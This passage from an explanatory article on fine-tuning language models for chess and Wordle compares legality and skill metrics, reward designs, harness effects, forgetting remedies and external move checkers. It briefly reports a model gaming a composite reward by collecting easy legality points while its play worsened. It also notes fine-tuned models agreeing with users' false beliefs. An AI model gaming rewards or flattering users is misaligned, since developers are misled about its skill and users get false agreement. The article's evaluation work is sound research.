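| Silent reasoning, before GRPO | 48% | 10% | 19 |
| Silent reasoning, after GRPO | 61% | 9% | 0 |

Every answer was in a readable format, so the illegal moves were not formatting errors. The share of legal moves rose from 38% to 61%, while the share of best moves stayed at 9–10%. The model became more reliable without becoming more skilful, which is the reverse of lag. The table has no row for the untuned Qwen3-14B, so it does not show whether imitation raised or lowered the share of legal moves.

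A single combined score would have hidden which ability changed. The GRPO reward was such a score. It gave −1 for an illegal move, an unreadable answer or a false checkmate claim, and between 0 and 1 for other moves, with less for a larger centipawn loss. If legal moves earned 0.5 on average at both the start and end of training, the rise in legality alone would lift the average reward from −0.43 to −0.09, but better moves could produce the same increase.

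An earlier version of the reward added separate scores for legality and move quality. The model learned to collect the easier points for legality, while its moves became measurably worse than those of the imitation checkpoint. Separate measurements of skill and legality revealed this trade-off, which is the reverse of the one developers usually worry about.

Scoring only the legal moves would have been misleading in another way. It would have made the model's play seem to decline, because the share of legal moves that were the best move fell from 24% (9 of 38) after imitation to 15% (9 of 61) after silent reasoning and GRPO. Yet the model found the best move nine times at both stages. A fairer comparison uses the 42 positions in which the silent model moved legally both before and after GRPO. In those positions, the median difference in centipawn loss was zero, and the mean favoured the earlier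 checkpoint by 19 centipawns.

Kshirsagar also decided in advance to stop training on silent reasoning if the legal-move rate fell below a floor of 20%. The rate was 46% after the first stage, 48% after the second and 19% after the third, so Kshirsagar cancelled the remaining two stages and returned to the second-stage checkpoint. The rate missed the floor by only one position, which could easily be chance, but the 29-point drop from the previous stage is hard to explain by chance. A floor of 38%, the imitation checkpoint's rate, would have caught the same failure by a much wider margin.

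### What 100 positions can show

These results are imprecise because the test is small. The rise from 38% to 61% is too large to plausibly be sampling noise, but the gain from GRPO on the silent model is less certain. Running the final checkpoint again on the same positions gave 58% instead of 61%, which Kshirsagar attributes to small numerical differences between runs.

The paper's figures allow a rough McNemar test of this gain. The silent model made 48 legal moves before GRPO and 58 in the second run afterwards, with 42 positions in common, so training fixed 16 positions and broke 6. The exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 5.2%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The original run of the same checkpoint scored 61%, which with the same overlap would mean 19 fixes and 6 regressions, for a p-value of 1.5%. Whether the gain is statistically significant therefore depends on which of the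 two runs is used.

Kshirsagar later tested the final checkpoint on 1,000 positions, including the original 100, and 56.7% of its moves were legal. This is a better estimate than 61%, but there is no equally large test of the model before GRPO, so the size of the gain remains uncertain. The paper also has only one training run per checkpoint, and testing more positions cannot show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

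The larger test also found five false checkmate claims, so GRPO had made them rare but not eliminated them. Finding none in 100 positions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. None of the 100 positions was a real checkmate, so a model that never announced checkmate would score perfectly. A complete test would also need positions that are checkmate.

### Reward curves and incoherent reasoning

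A reward curve during reinforcement learning has the same weakness as the loss, since it covers only what the reward measures. For example, *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, from July 2025, trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. In the main experiments, the prompt included a list of legal moves.

The study compared two reward designs. The sparse reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The dense reward was a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move, so a good second choice still earned some reward. Both designs added 0.1 for marking the reasoning and answer correctly and 0.1 for writing in English.

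The dense reward generally worked better than the sparse reward, which failed completely for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama. Even with the dense reward, accuracy levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles, compared with the 60–80% that the paper gives for human experts. When the models were trained before reinforcement learning to imitate about 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3, their explanations became more thorough, but accuracy levelled off no higher, and Llama's fell.

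The paper suggests that the models lacked the basic chess knowledge that reinforcement learning could build on. Before training, none of them ever wrote out the correct board when given a position and one to five moves. This explanation is plausible, but the models were small and the training made only one pass through the puzzles, so the ceiling may not apply to larger models or longer training.

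The paper also includes one sample of each model's reasoning under each reward, and the sparse-reward samples are incoherent. Llama's reasoning is a long string of unrelated words, and its answer begins with a move that was not on the list. Qwen2.5-3B's sample has a few muddled sentences and no move. Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning is also garbled, but it ends with a readable, legal move.

The accuracy curves showed this decay only in part. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama, a developer could have seen from the poor accuracy that training was failing, but not that the text had become incoherent. For Qwen2.5-7B, a developer might have had no warning, because the model's final move could earn the full chess reward however muddled the reasoning was, and neither of the two smaller rewards measured whether the text made sense.

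These samples are weak evidence that sparse rewards cause incoherence, because there is only one per model and reward, and none from before training. Llama's reasoning under the dense reward was also muddled, although it was shorter and followed by a legal move.

Under GRPO with the sparse reward, the model learned nothing about chess from puzzles on which every attempt failed. The training objective also included a small entropy term, which normally encourages more varied output. With little else to guide the model, this term might gradually have made its text more random, though the paper did not test this explanation.

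A developer can look for this kind of decay by saving answers to the same 20 or so prompts at every checkpoint and reading them. Automatic measures can cover more answers. Useful ones include the length of the reasoning, the share of answers with a readable move, the entropy, and how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A sharp rise in entropy can be as much of a warning as a sharp fall. When Kshirsagar tried a higher learning rate for GRPO, legality collapsed at the same steps where the distance from the starting model first rose.

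### Completion failures that come from the test software

The program that runs a test, called a harness, controls what happens when a model exceeds a limit or gives an unreadable answer, so it can create or hide completion failures. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, changed how its *Chess Puzzles* (2025) benchmark handles these cases.

The benchmark has 100 positions, each with a single best move. In the original version, the harness scored a puzzle as unanswered if the model reached its output limit before giving a move. Generality Labs, an independent auditor, found that several configurations of Anthropic's Claude models often used up their token budgets without answering. It recommended reporting these failures separately from wrong moves.

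In version 2, the harness prompts the model to continue after a cut-off. If the model uses up its total budget of a million tokens, the harness prompts it for an immediate answer at the lowest reasoning effort and marks that answer as forced. Epoch AI describes the version 2 scores as broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable, and no longer displays the version 1 results.

This is fairer to a model that was still working on a difficult position when it hit a technical limit, but it can hide a problem that tuning has caused. Suppose the starting model fails to stop in time on 2 of the 100 puzzles and the tuned model fails on 12. Under the old rules, their completion rates would be 98% and 88%. Under the new rules, both could reach 100%, and some of the forced guesses might be right. Only someone who counted the continuations and forced answers would see that the tuned model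 now runs on more often.

The benchmark also scores an illegal move the same as a legal but inferior one, so it cannot replace a legality test under either set of rules.

Ordinary software updates can have similar effects. Epoch AI built the benchmark with Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) for Inspect lists two fixes from October 2026 that stop certain limits from ending a whole test item. The fixes concern agents and their tools, so they probably don't affect the chess puzzles. But a developer who installed the update halfway through training an agent could see its completion rate rise even if the model hadn't changed.

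A model's score can vary greatly with the harness used to test it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark with the benchmark creator's harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. A developer who has to change the harness during training should therefore rerun the starting model under the new version before comparing it with any later checkpoint.

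## Ways to keep reliability while training for skill

If checkpoints become less reliable during training, a developer can change how training updates the weights, train the model against the errors that remain, or add a program that rejects invalid answers. Adding data of a kind the training set lacks can also help. For example, adding long games helped ChessLLM.

### Smaller steps when the loss is high

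Training on new material can damage what a model already knew, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing the original training data into fine-tuning limits the damage, but companies rarely release that data. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes FINCH, a schedule that adjusts the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights.

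They define forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on old tasks. If step $i$ has learning rate $\eta_i$ and the current batch of examples has loss $L_i$, then

$$\text{forgetting}_i \le C_1\,\eta_i\sqrt{L_i} + C_2\,\eta_i^2 L_i$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants that depend on the network. In the proof, the length of a step limits how much the old answers can change. That length is the learning rate times the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights, and the gradient grows no faster than the square root of the loss. The bound is therefore loosest when the loss is high, usually early in training. FINCH keeps the first term roughly constant by setting

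$$\eta_i = \min\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar{L}_i + \varepsilon}},\ \eta_{\text{max}}\right)$$

$\bar{L}_i$ is a running average of recent batch losses, $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero, and $\eta_{\text{max}}$ caps the learning rate. With a base rate of 0.00001, a loss of 4 halves the rate and a loss of 0.25 doubles it. The usual schedule does nearly the opposite, peaking soon after training starts and then declining.

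*Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) gives more weight to examples on which the starting model has a low loss. This keeps the fine-tuned model close to the starting model, but it also gives less weight to examples with new names and facts, because the starting model has a high loss on them.

Prashant and colleagues compared these methods by teaching Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. The table shows accuracy on the new facts, followed by changes from the starting model. In the hallucination test, the model had to identify which of two answers was made up.

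| | New facts | TruthfulQA | Hallucination test | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.5% | | | |
| Standard tuning | 83.5% | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |
| More weight on easy examples | 77.5% | −11.7 | −8.2 | +12.8 |
| Ignoring the hardest tokens | 53.8% | −0.7 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| Low-rank adapters | 82.3% | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
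| Halving the update | 82.5% | −19.9 | −7.8 | +17.5 |

The model learned about as much with FINCH as with standard fine-tuning, and its truthfulness was damaged much less. Ignoring the hardest tokens did even less damage, but the model learned almost nothing. Low-rank adapters did not reduce the damage on TruthfulQA, even though they involve training far fewer parameters.

The calibration result is harder to interpret because the Brier score rises when a model becomes less accurate, even if its confidence stays the same. The score is the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), here multiplied by 100. If a model stated 90% confidence in every TruthfulQA answer, its extra wrong answers alone would raise the score by about 11 points after standard tuning and 2 after FINCH. The remaining increase would be about 4 points for standard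 tuning and 7 for FINCH, so FINCH's smaller total increase doesn't show that it kept confidence better matched to accuracy. On a chemistry task, where FINCH fully preserved TruthfulQA accuracy, its Brier score rose by 2.6 points, compared with 1.4 for standard tuning.

Standard tuning on the author facts also shortened the model's average answer on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 1,721 characters to 572, and the model's score fell by 9.4 points. With FINCH, the score rose by 0.5 points.

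Prashant and colleagues report that FINCH reduced forgetting by 93% across three tasks and two models. The figure comes from adding up average changes on four general benchmarks, which totaled −61.9 points for standard tuning and −3.9 for FINCH. Gains can cancel losses in these totals, and individual benchmarks still fell by up to 5.1 points with FINCH.

A simpler remedy is to keep the usual schedule but lower the learning rate throughout. On the author facts, this limited the average drop on the general benchmarks to 1.5 points, but accuracy reached only 65.8%. The team chose that rate to keep forgetting below two points, whereas it chose the settings for standard tuning to maximise accuracy. An intermediate rate might have come closer to FINCH, so it is unclear how much of FINCH's benefit comes from adapting the rate to the loss.

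The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which rescales gradients and so weakens the link between the loss and step length. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. None of the target tasks was a long game, so FINCH's effect on legal-move or completion rates is unknown.

### Preference pairs that differ in one error

When a program can detect the errors that remain, a developer can train against them directly. Li did this for Wordle with preference pairs, each containing two replies to the same game history. The preferred reply comes from a successful game, and a program makes the rejected reply by adding one error to it. For example, if the model has already guessed "crane" and the preferred reply is "moist", the program might change it to "crane", which repeats a guess, or to "mois", which is too short.

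Anything the two replies share before the error cancels out in DPO's loss, so training acts mainly on the guess. Pairs of whole dialogues don't focus training this way, and they broke the game format in an experiment Li abandoned. For chess, a pair that differs only in the move could contrast the legal Bf4 with the illegal Bd5 in the earlier position with the captured bishop, but Li did not test the method on chess.

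The first pass used 1,905 pairs to discourage repeated guesses and guesses of the wrong length. The repeated guesses disappeared, but invented words and doubled answer lines appeared, so a second pass with 1,906 pairs targeted those. In a third round, the model played Wordle itself, trying two alternative replies at early turns, and was trained to prefer the reply that led to the better result. This round produced only 77 pairs.

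The table shows the clemscore for the whole development set of 14 games and the results for its three plain Wordle episodes. The last row is explained below.

| | Clemscore | Wordle episodes finished | Repeated guesses per finished episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 43.85 | 2 of 3 | 3.0 |
| After first pass | 46.83 | 0 of 3 | |
| After second pass | 45.52 | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| After third round | 48.52 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
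| With the update scaled to 85% | 50.43 | 0 of 3 | |

The model did not find the hidden word in any of these episodes at any stage. The repairs helped it follow the rules of plain Wordle but did not make it better at guessing. Three episodes are too few to estimate a completion rate.

The effect on the overall score is also uncertain. When Li ran the same stages in a separate experiment, the first pass added 1.5 points and the second added 1.3, but the third lowered the score by 2.1. Only the first pass raised the score in both experiments. Five more attempts to repair the finished model with preference tuning, using various kinds of corrections, all lowered the score, to between 44.15 and 48.92.

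### Scaling down the update

By the end of these repairs, the model had lost several points on ordinary benchmarks. Li recovered some of that performance without more training, by shrinking the total change to the weights:

$$W(s) = W_{\text{base}} + s\,\Delta$$

Here $W_{\text{base}}$ stands for the starting weights and $\Delta$ for everything that tuning added. Setting $s = 0$ restores the starting model, and $s = 1$ gives the tuned one. Li looked for the value with the best static score $S$, an average over ordinary benchmarks, among those that kept the clemscore $C$ above a minimum:

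$$s^\star = \arg\max_s S(W(s)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(W(s)) \ge C_{\min}$$

The chosen value was 0.85. The clemscore rose from 48.52 to 50.43 (the average of two evaluations), but the model went from finishing all three plain Wordle episodes to finishing none. It had started guessing words of the wrong length again, an error the first pass had targeted.

Removing 15% of an update can completely undo a repair, especially one that only just worked, because the evaluation always takes the model's most probable token. In an invented example, suppose the right token's score minus the wrong token's score is −1.0 before tuning and +0.1 afterwards. If this difference changes in proportion to $s$, the fraction of the update kept, then at $s = 0.85$ it is $-1.0 + 0.85 \times 1.1 = -0.065$, and the model makes the old mistake again.

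This failure barely lowers the clemscore. Plain Wordle had a quality of zero, so once the model finished no episodes of it, the game dropped out of the quality average, which raised the average. If the model had been finishing 85% of episodes on average and nothing else had changed, the share played would fall to about 78%, but average quality would rise by a factor of 14/13. The clemscore would fall by about 0.7 points, from 48.52 to 47.86. Small improvements elsewhere could easily hide that drop.

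The rise to 50.43 may be mostly noise. When Li merged the scaled update into the weights, the merged model scored 48.70 and 49.10, close to the 48.52 before scaling. It also finished none of the three episodes, although it finished 43% of plain Wordle episodes in the official hidden tests.

The static average concealed similar changes. In the official evaluation it was 44.24 for the starting model and 44.14 for the final one, but the individual benchmarks moved much more:

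| | Starting model | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 0.00 | 30.47 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 68.52 | 51.85 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional intelligence) | 64.78 | 56.43 |
| CLadder (causal reasoning) | 48.51 | 46.53 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 40.71 | 38.05 |

Without BBH, average quality falls from 55.6 to 48.2. The fall in IFEval is the most relevant to reliability, because IFEval tests whether answers meet explicit requirements. Li suggests setting a separate minimum for each benchmark, which would stop a large gain in one from offsetting losses in the others. A minimum for each game would have ruled out the version that finished no Wordle games.

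Update scaling also doesn't always prevent forgetting. The "halving the update" row in Prashant and colleagues' comparison uses the same formula with $s = 0.5$, yet the model lost more on TruthfulQA than it did with standard tuning, possibly because the team chose this method's settings for the best result on the new task. To learn as much with half its update, the model may have needed a much larger update before it was halved.

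### Putting a checker after the model

A program that checks every answer before anyone uses it can guarantee that each answer used is valid, while better training only makes errors less likely. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loop in which a language model suggests a plan, separate programs check it, and the model tries again with their criticism added to the prompt.

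According to *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), the checkers make such a system sound, meaning that it accepts only valid answers. Whether it is also complete, meaning that it finds a valid answer whenever one exists, depends on what the model suggests. A perfect checker can therefore reject every wrong answer and still leave the task unfinished. In a travel-planning test in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo produced a plan that met every requirement only 20.6% of the time, even with up to ten rounds.

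In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang applied the loop to the checkmate puzzles used to test KinGPT. One checker tested whether a move was legal, and another used Stockfish to test whether it improved the position. The model had up to ten tries. The table compares the loop with a single try and with ten tries without feedback. Each cell gives the share of positions with a legal move, then the share with a correct one.

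| | One try | Ten unaided tries | Up to ten tries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 5.5%, 0.7% | 51.5%, 3.8% | 81.3%, 12.1% |
| RedPajama-3B | 19.3%, 1.2% | 50.8%, 2.0% | 95.3%, 21.2% |
| ChessGPT-base | 83.7%, 27.9% | 99.5%, 58.7% | 98.3%, 33.8% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 76.3%, 21.3% | 94.8%, 38.0% | 97.3%, 29.6% |

Feedback helped the untuned RedPajama-3B far more than extra tries did. Tang compares these gains with those from the chess training that turned RedPajama-3B into ChessGPT-base. But in that comparison, RedPajama-3B gets ten tries with feedback, while ChessGPT-base gets one try without it. With ten tries and no feedback, ChessGPT-base found the correct move in 58.7% of positions, nearly three times RedPajama-3B's best result.

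ChessGPT-base also did worse with feedback (33.8%) than with ten unaided tries (58.7%). Tang suggests that a checker helps less when the model has already learned some of the information the checker provides. That would explain a small benefit, but not a fall. The feedback may also have made the prompt unlike anything in the model's training data, though the paper does not test this.

After an illegal move, the feedback in the next prompt listed every legal move, and after a legal but wrong one, it listed the alternatives. The rise to 95.3% legality therefore shows mainly that RedPajama-3B could copy a move from a list. Its accuracy may also owe little to chess ability. The paper's two sample positions have 50 and 33 legal moves. Tang did not test a random player, but one that chose from such lists nine times would find a single winning move in roughly 17% to 25% of cases, a range that includes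 RedPajama-3B's 21.2%.

### When the checker already knows the answer

A more basic objection to the accuracy checker in Tang's experiment is that anyone who has the checker, Stockfish, can play its move and leave out the language model. Stockfish also supplied the correct answers for scoring, and it solved the puzzles even with only 0.05 seconds per move.

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) raises a related objection to prompting a model repeatedly until it gets a problem right. It compares people who do this to the questioners of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues. The model may only be guessing while the person, who can tell right answers from wrong ones, steers it to the solution. The paper recommends replacing the person with a program that verifies the final answer. In Tang's experiment, however, the program also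 had access to the solution.

The objection does not apply to the legality checker, which tests whether a move follows the rules, not whether it is the best one. Nor does it apply to a travel-plan checker, which can reject an impossible trip by adding up costs and comparing dates, without being able to plan a good one.

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of checker on games. They note that 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a chess competition came from illegal moves. They had the model write a program to recognise legal moves, rather than tuning the model itself. The program played games until it made an error, and the model then revised it using up to five failed moves and the game's error messages. This took 14.5 rounds of revision on average, and 64 for standard chess.

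The team had removed any lists of available moves from the games. In new test games, the finished programs still made only legal moves across all 145 games. These tests cannot rule out mistakes in rare positions, but they are much stronger evidence than a few puzzles.

During play, the language model chose each move without an engine's recommendations, and the program sent illegal moves back with a warning. In 16 one-player games, this check raised the model's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, above the 0.707 of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 16 two-player games against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the check won 56.3% of matches and lost 38.2%.

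A checker doesn't change the model's weights, so it causes no forgetting. But every rejected answer requires another call to the model, and someone has to write the checker or test one that a model wrote. The checker also catches only the errors it was built to detect. In chess, for example, a checker that only tests whether moves are legal will accept a move that loses the queen.

### Tasks with and without a checker

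Programs can check moves in board games, run code against its tests, verify formal proofs, and check whether a schedule meets its stated limits. They can also check the format of many answers, such as those to the medical quiz questions mentioned earlier, but not whether the marked answer is medically correct.

Essays have no such test of quality. Lou and colleagues left out nine games in which players write free text, including Mafia and Codenames. A program can check a factual answer against a database only if the database contains the fact, in which case it may be simpler to look the answer up.

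Having a language model check its own answers is risky. Kambhampati and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4 had to colour a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. Letting it criticise its own solutions made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones. Newer models may be better at this. But if fine-tuning has made a model agree with users' false beliefs, as the warmth training did, it may also approve its own wrong answers.
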